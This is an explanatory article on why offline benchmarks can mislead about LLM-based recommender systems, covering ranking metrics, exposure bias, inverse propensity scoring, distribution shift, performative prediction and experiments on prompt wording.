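# Why offline benchmarks mislead about the trustworthiness of LLM-based recommenders

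## What offline recommendation benchmarks measure and what they hold fixed

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to browse, a few items that a particular person is likely to want. Shops, video platforms, music services and news sites use them. Traditional recommenders mostly use collaborative filtering, which learns patterns from many people's clicks, purchases and ratings, and scores an item for one person by what people with similar records chose. More recently, researchers and companies have also built LLM-based recommenders, in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses, ranks or generates the recommended items.

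Researchers judge most LLM-based recommenders with offline benchmarks, which score a recommender without live users, against a log, a fixed record of what people clicked, bought, watched or rated. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) cites a 2023 count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation. Offline tests are common because anyone can rerun them on the same data, and nobody has to recruit participants or get access to a working platform. But researchers now also use offline scores as evidence that an LLM-based recommender is fair, robust or truthful, and how well the scores support those claims depends on the details of the test.

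### Four ways to use an LLM as a recommender

The simplest way to use an LLM as a recommender is to prompt an off-the-shelf model, which needs no training on recommendation data. A researcher writes a person's history and a list of candidate items into the prompt as text, asks the model to rank the items, and reads the ranking from the reply.

A second way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on records of what people did and what they chose next. TALLRec, for example, is an LLM tuned on user histories that were turned into written instructions. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews it among more than 200 studies.

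A model that writes out titles can write a title that doesn't exist. Some developers therefore give every item a code, called a semantic ID. They convert the item's description into a vector, then compress the vector into a short, fixed-length sequence of tokens. They train the LLM to generate the next item's code from a history of such codes. *PLUM* (2025) describes a system of this kind that YouTube has launched. Its developers further trained a pre-trained LLM on user behaviour and on text that links the codes to their meaning, then fine-tuned it to retrieve items.

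An LLM can also recommend in conversation, where the user can clarify a preference, criticise a suggestion or ask about it at each turn (*A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, 2025). In more elaborate versions, the model acts as an agent that keeps a memory of the user, calls search tools and revises its answer before replying. Amazon has deployed LLM-based recommendation in its shopping assistant, Rufus.

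Platforms also use LLMs to support conventional recommenders, for instance by turning product descriptions into features. The term "LLM-based recommender" doesn't cover these systems here, because the conventional model still makes the recommendations.

### An offline test, step by step

In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025) ran a nearly standard offline test of prompted LLMs. They used logs from eight public datasets covering Yelp businesses, Microsoft news, recipes and five categories of Amazon products. From each dataset, they drew 100 light users, with 6 to 11 recorded interactions, and 100 heavy users, with 31 or more, for a total of 1,600 users.

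For each person, they hid the most recent item and kept everything earlier as the history, a method called leave-one-out. They then mixed the hidden item with nine others picked at random from items the person had not interacted with. In the prompt, they gave the model the history, with titles, categories and descriptions, and asked it to rank the ten candidates. The score depends only on where the hidden item ranks.

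In one published example, a user had given *The Bourne Legacy* five stars. The model ranked ten candidates in the order 4, 9, 8, 6, 1, 3, 2, 7, 10, 5, with *The Bourne Identity* (4) first and *Cooking French, Vol. 2* (5) last. Suppose the hidden film was candidate 8, which the model ranked third. Two standard metrics convert that rank into a score.

Hit@k is 1 if the hidden item is among the top k and 0 if it isn't. Some papers call it the hit rate, and with a single hidden item it equals recall, as *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) points out. The other score, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also gives credit for a higher place. With one hidden item at rank $r$, it is

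$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \text{ if } r \le k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For k = 3 the possible results are these:

| Rank of the hidden item | Hit@3 | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/log₂2 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/log₂3 ≈ 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/log₂4 = 0.50 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate 8 therefore earns a Hit@3 of 1 and an nDCG@3 of 0.50. The benchmark result is the average over all users.

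A random ranking of ten items is equally likely to put the hidden item in any position. Its expected Hit@3 is 3/10, or 0.30, and its expected nDCG@3 is (1 + 0.63 + 0.50)/10, or about 0.21. These values, rather than zero, are the baselines for scores on this kind of test. Average scores also don't show how results vary between users. A recommender that ranks the hidden item third for every user gets an nDCG@3 of 0.50, and so does one that ranks it first for half the users and last for the other half.

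Small procedural decisions also affect benchmark scores. When a model returned only part of a ranking, Kusano and colleagues filled in the rest at random, and after five failed attempts they used a fully random order. This is a reasonable way to keep an experiment running, but it gives a model that never answers an expected Hit@3 of 0.30, even though a customer using that model would get no recommendations.

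The choice of candidates has a much larger effect. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of list. One mixed the hidden item with randomly drawn items, because a whole catalogue would not fit in the prompt. The other pooled the top choices of several conventional recommenders for the LLM to reorder, so that the wrong answers were plausible. Random wrong answers are easy to beat. One of the paper's datasets, Amazon beauty products, has 12,101 items. If a recommender would rank the hidden item 1,000th in that whole catalogue, where no shopper would see it, each randomly drawn competitor has only about an 8% chance of ranking above it. Against nine such competitors, the hidden item lands in the top three about 97% of the time.

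*On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) separates an item's global rank, among everything in the catalogue, from its sampled rank, among the few items drawn for the test. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) ranked against all available items and got much lower absolute scores than studies that used samples. It also warns that full and sampled ranking can be inconsistent, so a sampled score may not show how good a model is.

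Researchers also disagree on what to hide. Mancino and colleagues recorded how 517 recommender papers published up to 2024 split their datasets. In the LLM-based group, 35% of the splits hid each user's last item, 10% hid one item chosen at random, 25% hid a larger random share, and 15% hid a later stretch of time. The papers did not describe another 10% clearly enough to classify. Even the popular last-item rule can cause a form of leakage. One person's last purchase may fall years before another's, so a model trained on everyone's earlier records can learn from events later than the one it has to predict.

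Ranking scores compare a list with a hidden item. To compare two lists, such as the recommendations before and after someone rewords a request, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five films with two in common contain eight distinct films, so their similarity is 2/8 = 0.25. Even if they share four films, the similarity is only 4/6, or 0.67. Jaccard similarity does not depend on order, so two lists with the same five films in opposite orders score 1.

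The main alternative to offline benchmarks is the A/B test, in which a platform randomly assigns live users to two versions of a system and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be sampling noise is evidence that the version caused it.

### Six dimensions of trustworthiness

Ranking scores measure accuracy, but a recommender can be accurate without being trustworthy. Wang and colleagues define a trustworthy recommender as a reliable service whose objectives and behaviour fit human values, and they divide trustworthiness into six dimensions. Each dimension has its own trustworthiness metrics, which are numbers that represent a property other than accuracy. The table gives one offline example for each dimension.

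| Dimension | Meaning | Example of an offline score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recommendations stay reliable under attack, noisy data or changed conditions | Fall in Hit@k or nDCG@k after researchers add noise to the data |
| Bias and fairness | The system does not favour some users or items for reasons other than relevance | Difference between the lists a model returns when only the user's stated gender changes |
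| Explainability | People can understand why the system recommended an item | Whether a generated explanation mentions features of the item found in real reviews |
| Factuality | Recommended items exist, and statements about them are true | Share of recommended titles that match nothing in the catalogue |
| Controllability | Users and platforms can steer the results | Gap between the share of a category that the user requested and its share of the list |
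| Privacy | Users' sensitive information stays protected | How far deleted records stop influencing the model's output |

These measurements are useful, but each is narrower than the property it stands for. For factuality, Jiang and colleagues count a title as invented if it matches no catalogue entry, ignoring capitals, spaces and special symbols. This catches a made-up film but misses a product that went off the market last year if the dataset's catalogue still lists it. The explainability score has a similar gap, because a fluent explanation can mention all the right features and have nothing to do with how the model reached its choice. On fairness, Wang and colleagues concede that a list which changes with the user's stated gender may reflect bias or ordinary personalisation, and the score alone can't separate the two.

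### The charge of over-optimism and the paper behind it

Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that LLM-based recommenders can be highly sensitive to prompts and to shifts in the data after deployment, so results on a single static benchmark "may lead to overly optimistic conclusions". They also write that many trust problems become visible only in real interactions and long-term deployment. For both claims, they cite only *Lusifer* (2024), by Ebrat, Paradalis and Rueda.

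*Lusifer* introduces a user simulator, an LLM that plays the part of a person rating films, so that a recommender can learn from simulated reactions instead of live ones. The paper uses the 100,000-rating and one-million-rating versions of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each user, the LLM reads up to 40 of the most recent films in the training data, ten at a time, and updates a summary of the person's tastes after each batch. It then uses the summary and the ten latest ratings to rate films from the test data from one to five stars. The paper compares these ratings with the person's real ones.

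The simulator did worse than conventional methods overall. On the smaller dataset, the best conventional method had a root-mean-square error (a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily) of 1.05 stars. The simulator's error was 1.57 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.19 with the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested. On the larger dataset, its error with GPT-4o-mini was 1.73, against 1.09 to 1.17 for the conventional methods. The paper reports better results for people with fewer than ten interactions, where the simulator with the larger Gemma model "outperformed most baselines in all metrics". This is true for error, where it beat three of the four baselines, but not for correlation with the real ratings, where it beat only one, by 0.222 to 0.221.

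Ebrat and colleagues share the worry that offline benchmarks give over-optimistic results, but they do not test it. They start from the premise that static datasets fail to capture how preferences change, and they offer their simulator as a remedy. In their experiments, they do not reword a recommender's prompt, move a recommender to new data, follow live users or compare an offline score with performance in use. Their closest finding is that putting numerical ratings into the written user profiles sometimes made predictions worse, but this concerns the information the simulator receives, not the wording of a request to a recommender. Wang and colleagues describe the simulated data as serving to train recommenders, but Ebrat and colleagues did not train one on it, and they list full integration with recommenders as future work. Their evidence for the simulator is itself an offline benchmark,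 a comparison with withheld ratings from a fixed log.

The citation therefore shows little more than that other researchers share this opinion, which may well be correct. Finding out whether offline scores are too optimistic, and by how much, requires experiments that change something a benchmark normally holds fixed and measure the result.

### The prompt, the data, the exposure and the user

A benchmark holds four things fixed, one of which is the prompt. Kusano and colleagues were unusual in comparing 23 types of prompt, but each type was a template that the researchers had written, with standard phrases that stayed the same for all 1,600 people. Actual users of a shopping assistant write their own requests, and their wording varies.

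The data distribution is also fixed. A log reflects the catalogue and users' tastes when the platform collected it. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* that scores such as nDCG typically assume a fixed catalogue and stable patterns of users and items. In use, products are added and removed, and tastes change. The resulting difference between the test data and the data a system handles in use is called distribution shift.

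Exposure, meaning which items the platform showed to a user, is harder to see in the data. People can't click on what they never saw, so a log partly reflects whatever recommender was running at the time. In the news dataset, the nine wrong answers were articles the platform had delivered but the person had not clicked. In the Amazon datasets, they were products missing from the person's history. The person might have preferred some of those to the hidden item, but the model still loses points for ranking them higher.

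Finally, offline benchmarks hold the user's behaviour fixed. Mancino and colleagues list feedback loops and the influence of recommendations on later behaviour among the things that offline evaluation leaves out. Someone using a live system can ignore a bad suggestion, rephrase the request, learn which phrasings work or give up and leave, and the platform may then train the next version of the model on what that person did. In an offline test, the user's choices are already recorded, so the model's ranking cannot change whether they watched the hidden film.

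## Theory: why a log cannot settle how a new recommender will behave

A platform that is thinking of replacing its recommender needs to know what users would do if the new one were running. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, define this quantity as an expected reward, where a reward is any response the platform counts, such as a click, a like or a purchase. For a recommender that shows one item per request, it is

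$$V(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a).$$

Here $x$ is the request plus whatever the system knows about the user, and $P(x)$ is how common that situation is. The recommender, or policy, is $\pi$, and it shows item $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. The average reward when a user in situation $x$ sees item $a$ is $q(x,a)$.

A log contains responses to the old recommender, the logging policy. An offline benchmark measures how well a new recommender agrees with those responses, and this agreement is a different quantity from $V$. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that recommendation often aims to change what people do, by making them aware of better choices, as well as predict it. A recommender that succeeds in changing what people do will often disagree with the log.

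### When the worse recommender matches more clicks

Suppose a log covers 1,000 requests. For each one, the old system picked item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Share of all clicks | Clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 82% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 18% | 20% |

One new recommender could always show A and another always show B. An offline test that hides each clicked item in turn gives "always A" a Hit@1 of 0.82 and "always B" 0.18. A leads only because the old system showed it nine times as often. People were twice as likely to click B when they saw it, so in use "always B" would get about 200 clicks per 1,000 requests and "always A" about 100, the reverse of the benchmark's ranking.

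Researchers call this distortion exposure bias. Users add to it by choosing what to watch and rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, measured the effect on a partly synthetic version of MovieLens in which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with the same skew toward high ratings as in the original data, and compared two flawed predictors. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, a much less serious error. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first predictor and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor appeared better. People rarely rate films they dislike, so the revealed data contained few of the first predictor's mistakes.

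Ranking tests that count unseen items as wrong answers are also biased. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that such tests may favour recommenders that heavily promote popular items, because recorded responses cluster on those items.

### Reweighting the log

If a platform knows how likely the old system was to show each item, it can correct for exposure bias. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The propensity $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the logging policy showed item $a$ in situation $x$. IPS multiplies each logged reward $r_i$ by the ratio of the new recommender's probability to the old one's, and averages over all $n$ requests:

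$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

This works because the old probabilities cancel. In situation $x$, the logging policy shows item $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the expected value of one weighted reward is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a),$$

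which is the new recommender's expected reward in that situation.

Take a policy that shows B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time. Each click on A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each click on B gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimate is

$$\frac{90 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} + 20 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1}}{1000} = \frac{10 + 180}{1000} = 0.19.$$

This answer is correct because, at these click rates, the policy should average 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.19 clicks per request.

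The method depends on correct propensities. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish experimental settings, where the system controls what people see and can record the probabilities, from observational settings, where users partly choose what they see and researchers have to estimate the probabilities. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking such estimates for exposure bias as an open problem. Most public datasets are observational. The Amazon data, for instance, contain people's reviews but not the products the shop showed them.

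The propensities also have to be right for each situation, not just on average. If the old system had shown B only to 100 known fans, the log would have the same totals as the table but no evidence about how the other 900 people respond to B, so the estimate of 0.19 could be far too high.

Jeunen and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out when discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the score behind nDCG, is an unbiased estimate of live reward. They need five assumptions:

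- What one session shows does not affect rewards in another.
- The chance that a user looks at an item depends only on its position.
- The reward from an item does not depend on the other items in the list.
- The reward depends on the item's quality and on whether the user looked at it.
- The logging policy gave some exposure to every item that the new recommender would show.

Even under these assumptions, the usual form of DCG is biased because it models attention as falling with the logarithm of the rank and doesn't divide by the exposure the old system gave each item.

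Normalising the score can also reverse a comparison. In a small example from the same paper, one recommender earns rewards of 1 and 1 from two users, and another earns 0 and 2.5. The second has the higher average reward, 1.25 against 1.00. But nDCG divides each user's score by the best score possible for that user, and the first recommender's average nDCG is 0.64, against 0.36 for the second. Leave-one-out tests avoid this problem because they hide only one item per user, so the best possible score is always 1 and dividing by it changes nothing.

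### Rarely shown and never shown items

IPS estimates become unreliable when the weights are large. In the example, estimating "always B" from the log gives each click on B a weight of 10, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.044, compared with about 0.013 for a live test with 1,000 showings of B. If the old system had shown B with probability 0.001, B would appear about once in 1,000 requests, with a weight of 1,000. The estimate would then be 1.0 if the one person who saw B clicked and 0 if not, while the true value is 0.20. IPS is still unbiased because the errors would average out over many such logs, but the platform has only one.

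Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, proves that the variance of the estimate is at most $M^2/n$ times the average squared weight, where $M$ is the largest possible reward. The average squared weight for "always B" is 10 in the original log and 1,000 in the log with the rare showings. Chapagain recommends that, with any estimated value, platforms report the largest weight, the effective sample size, and the share of the new recommender's choices that the log does not cover.

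Lists make the weights much larger. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, treat each ranked list as a single choice. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick and order 10 items out of 100, so the old system will almost never have shown the exact list that a new one proposes. Jeunen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each item's reward is independent of its neighbours, which lets them weight items separately. Another option is to cap the weights. This lowers the variance but adds bias, and no cap kept both low enough on logs from the advertising company Criteo. Capping also discounts rewards from the choices that the new system makes much more often than the old one, which is where its designers expect an improvement.

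Reweighting cannot estimate how people would respond to an item the old system never showed. Suppose a third item, C, is absent from the log, and a new recommender shows B half the time and C half the time. The clicks on B contribute 20 × (0.5/0.1)/1000 = 0.10 to the estimate. C contributes nothing because the log has no responses to C. If people would click C 30% of the time, the true value is 0.25, but the IPS estimate is 0.10.

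Full support means that $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is above zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that without it, IPS misses exactly the reward that the new recommender would earn from the unsupported items. This error is a bias, so logging more requests under $\pi_0$ does not remove it. They also construct cases in which a system trained with IPS on unlimited data picks a bad policy over a good one.

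A log without full support can still limit the possible answers. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part the log identifies and a part it doesn't, and puts bounds on the second part. C's click rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the new recommender's value lies between 0.10 and 0.60. This range is valid but too wide to show whether the new recommender is better than the old one, which earned 0.11. The paper's method can narrow such ranges by assuming that similar users respond similarly to an item, but this requires that some users have seen the item, and nobody has seen C.

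### A model that can name any item

An LLM that writes its own recommendations is an extreme case of this problem. It can name any product in a shop's catalogue, including products that arrived after the log ended. In large catalogues, according to Sachdeva and colleagues, the logging policy may support only a small percentage of items. In systems that first select candidates and then rank them, Chapagain writes, replacing the candidate selector changes both the value of the system and the data available for estimating it. An LLM that generates items freely replaces the selector with something much less restricted. The log is therefore least informative about the recommendations that differ most from the old system's, and those recommendations are a large part of the reason for trying an LLM.

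Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies. A platform can forbid unsupported items, use a second model to predict the missing rewards, or allow only policies that rarely choose unsupported items. They found the last remedy particularly effective for training. But for an LLM, forbidding unsupported items means testing a different recommender from the one the developers want to launch. It also prevents them from learning whether the model's unfamiliar suggestions are good.

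Using another LLM to predict the missing rewards is now popular. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) argues that propensity weighting still requires an exact match between item codes, corrects only for items that people saw, and neglects good items with no recorded response. An LLM judge can fill these gaps because it can rate any item. But the estimate is then biased by the judge's average error on the unsupported items. If the judge predicts a 40% click rate for C and the true rate is 10%, the new recommender's estimated value is 0.30 when it should be 0.15, and nothing in the log would reveal the mistake.

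### Changes in requests, preferences and exposure

Three parts of the formula for $V$ can differ between a log and a deployed system, and each corresponds to a different kind of distribution shift.

| What changes | Part of the formula | Can the old log correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks and what they ask | $P(x)$ | Yes, by reweighting situations, if the log contains them |
| What people want, given the same request | $q(x,a)$ | No, it takes new responses |
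| What the system shows | $\pi_0$ gives way to $\pi$ | Yes, by IPS, if the old system showed those items |

IPS corrects for exposure and assumes that the other two stay the same. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 requests came from people shopping for themselves, who click B 25% of the time, and 200 came from people looking for gifts, who never click B. The average is 20%, as before. In December the proportions reverse, and B's click rate falls to 5%. If both groups click A 10% of the time, A is now the better choice, although nobody's taste has changed. A platform that records the purpose of each visit could predict this from the old log, but one that doesn't would see an unexplained drop in B's click rate, which would look like a change in preferences. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the log contains. Castells and Jannach give the example of a restaurant that is a good recommendation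 in summer but not in winter. If $x$ includes the season, the change from summer to winter is a shift in situations; otherwise, it is a shift in what people want.

Conversational recommenders are especially vulnerable to shifts in requests. Datasets of clicks or ratings usually contain no requests in words, so researchers have to invent them. A log of MovieLens ratings doesn't cover a user who types "something like that film with the spinning top, but shorter", and reweighting the ratings can't add the missing request.

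The table also helps show which trustworthiness metrics are most at risk. A test of whether a recommended title exists needs only the model's output and an up-to-date catalogue, so a shift in requests can affect it but a shift in preferences can't. A measure of whether two groups of users are equally satisfied depends on their responses, so all three shifts can distort it. This measure also needs full support within each group. If the old system never showed a product to women, we can't tell from the log whether a new recommender would serve women and men equally well.

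### When predictions change the data

The recommender itself often causes $q(x,a)$ to drift, a possibility the argument has so far left out. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch and so helps make the prediction true. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves false, because drivers crowd onto a road that was forecast to be clear.

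Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such effects. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ has an expected loss, or penalty for error, on a fixed distribution of data $D$. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it as $D(\theta)$. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

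$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

An offline test measures the new recommender's loss on $D(\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the old model. That loss can differ from the loss after deployment even if the log is enormous, covers every item and comes from last week.

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video, and gives the video more prominence when the prediction is higher. Suppose also that the average outcome is

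$$\text{outcome} = 10 + 0.5 \times \text{prediction}.$$

The platform collected its log while its prediction was 0, so the average in the log is 10 minutes. A new model that predicts 10 looks perfect offline. When the platform deploys it, the video becomes more prominent and the average rises to 15. When the platform retrains the model on the new data, the model predicts 15, and the average moves again.

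| Stage | Prediction in use | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First deployment | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| After one retraining | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| After two retrainings | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| In the limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The process settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A model that predicted 20 from the start would have been right in use, but it would have been wrong by 10 minutes on the original log and so would have failed the benchmark. The first error in use, the jump from 10 to 15, doesn't depend on retraining, so an off-the-shelf LLM that nobody retrains can cause it too.

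Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Third, when the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution must move by at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/\beta$. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the watch-time case with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

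Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. In the watch-time case, a feedback strength of 1 instead of 0.5 would add 10 minutes to the prediction every round.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about strong feedback. He splits the outcome into a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and the effect of the model's own prediction. If the platform penalises large predictions or rescales them after every round, retraining can recover the relative sizes of the stable signals even when feedback is very strong. For example, if clicks depended 90% on display rank and 10% on quality, such retraining would eventually rank videos by quality.

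This result holds only if feedback works similarly across items. When it differs, Hardt's formula for ordinary retraining gives each item a stable prediction equal to its signal divided by one minus its feedback strength. If people would watch video X for 10 minutes and video Y for 12 without promotion, and the feedback strengths are 0.5 for X and 0.2 for Y, the stable predictions are 10/0.5 = 20 for X and 12/0.8 = 15 for Y. The platform ends up ranking X first because promotion helps X more, although people prefer Y when neither is promoted.

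### Why a stable recommender need not be a good one

At a stable point, new data give the platform no reason to change its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. The model fits the data because it helped produce them, but a very different model might do better on the data it would produce.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable point can even be the worst choice available. Their abstract example can be read as a platform deciding how heavily to promote a genre. Let $\theta$ be the amount of promotion, from 0 to 10, and $z$ the public's interest in the genre. Promotion earns $\theta z$ and costs $\theta^2/2$. If the platform takes interest as given, its best choice is $\theta = z$. But suppose promotion creates interest, with $z = 0.75\,\theta$. Each time the platform retrains, it sets promotion equal to the interest it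 has just measured, which is three quarters of the previous promotion level. Promotion, interest and profit all shrink towards zero. Promoting the genre at the maximum level would have earned 75 at a cost of 50. All three of the theorem's convergence conditions hold here, so retraining does converge, but to zero promotion, the least profitable policy.

When feedback is weak, the danger is usually smaller. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within a certain distance of every optimal one, and that this distance shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings the distance is so large that the guarantee rules nothing out.

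The recommender that scores best on the platform's own measure can also be bad for users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a platform can reduce its performative risk by learning what people want or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Both make predictions more accurate in use, so even with a good live accuracy score, we can't tell whether the recommender serves people's tastes or has narrowed them. Stability doesn't imply fairness either, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that add explicit protection for underrepresented groups to the retraining procedure.

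### How large the gap is

These theorems establish that an offline score can be badly wrong about a deployed recommender, and they identify conditions under which weighting can correct the score or retraining can close the gap. They don't establish how wrong the scores of actual LLM-based recommenders are. The log in the watch-time case contains one fact, an average of 10 minutes at a prediction of 0, and this fits any strength of feedback:

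| Feedback strength | Outcome after deploying a prediction of 10 | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 100 |

The offline result is exactly right if the strength is 0, but with a strength of 0.9 the system eventually settles at ten times the offline figure. More data from the same log would make the average of 10 more precise but would not rule out any of the four rows.

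Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback strength. In the worked case, the prediction went from 0 to 10 and then from 10 to 15. The second step was half as large as the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. This assumes that the stable signal and the feedback strength stayed constant between rounds. If tastes changed, or if people learned to game the system, as in models of strategic users, the ratio no longer measures feedback alone. Researchers without a live platform can simulate the loop, but they have to choose the feedback strength themselves.

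## Prompt experiments: how wording and order change ranking accuracy

Researchers can't use a fixed log to learn how users would react to a new recommender, but they can change the prompt and rerun the same test. The users, hidden items and candidates stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the prompt, apart from a little randomness in the model's replies. The prompt is therefore the easiest of a benchmark's fixed conditions to study.

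### Twenty-three prompts for the same 1,600 users

Kusano and colleagues' plain prompt contains a person's history, the ten candidates and a request to rank them. Another 20 prompts add to this prompt or rearrange it. Some tell the model to think step by step, some give it a role, and one says that the results will affect the writer's career. Others make the model criticise its first answer or combine several answers.

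The researchers ran the first 21 prompts on all 1,600 users with five cheap models. A random ranking would get an nDCG@3 of about 0.21.

| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.458 | 0.408 (pretend to be the user) | 0.487 (ReAct) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.439 | 0.437 (begin with "You are Frederick") | 0.495 (ReAct) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.432 | 0.369 (ReAct) | 0.460 (Step-Back) |
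| Phi-4 | 0.417 | 0.371 (summarise the items first) | 0.436 (Step-Back) |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.389 | 0.348 (Step-Back) | 0.398 (Rephrase) |

The gap between the best and worst prompts ranges from 0.05 to 0.09. For GPT-4.1-mini, the best prompt's advantage over a random ranking is 40% larger than the worst prompt's.

Kusano and colleagues single out three prompts as especially effective for cheap models. With Rephrase, the model restates and expands the task before it answers. With Step-Back, it considers the principles behind the question. With ReAct, it works through the candidates in labelled steps of observation, thought and action. These prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama by 4% to 12%, but they were less reliable with other models. ReAct was the best prompt for those two models and the worst for GPT-4o-mini, and its average over all five models was 0.427, the same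 as the plain prompt's.

"Let's think step by step", which is well known for helping with other language tasks, did not help here. It left the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama unchanged to three decimal places and slightly lowered those of the other three models.

For stronger models, the researchers cut the sample to 160 users to save money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain prompt and between 0.609 and 0.628 with the three elaborate ones, which cost more than twice as much to run. Turning on its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, lowered the score to 0.555. The researchers therefore recommend the plain prompt for the most accurate models. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, because ReAct raised its score from 0.526 to 0.561.

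These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the particular winners are no longer current. The finding that a prompt's effect depends on the model is more lasting.

### Why one prompt can pick the wrong model

GPT-4.1-mini scores higher than Llama under 11 of the 21 prompts and lower under the other ten, and the two models' average scores differ by less than 0.001. A paper that used only the plain prompt, where GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.458 and Llama 0.439, would report GPT-4.1-mini as the better recommender.

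Changing the prompt can also make a more expensive model score below a cheaper one. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini by 0.526 to 0.475 under the plain prompt, but lost by 0.515 to 0.550 under Rephrase. With 160 users, the standard error of each score can be as high as 0.04, so either gap could be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who tested only one of these prompts would not see that the other gave the opposite result.

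Using the same prompt for every model favours whichever model suits that prompt. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids this problem, but a team that spends more effort on its own model's prompt can then get a higher score without having a better model.

### What the comparison leaves out

Most of the 23 prompt types do more than reword a request. For example, ReAct changes the procedure, and summarising the items changes the information the model receives. Strictly speaking, prompt sensitivity is a change in output when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. The cleanest test of it here is a prompt that contains the plain prompt twice. The repetition adds no information, but it raised Llama's nDCG@3 from 0.439 to 0.472 and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.458 to 0.428.

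Each prompt also included only one person's history. This isolates the effect of the prompt and suits services that can't share data between users, but most platforms can also use what similar customers bought. We can't tell from these results whether wording would matter as much if the prompt included that information.

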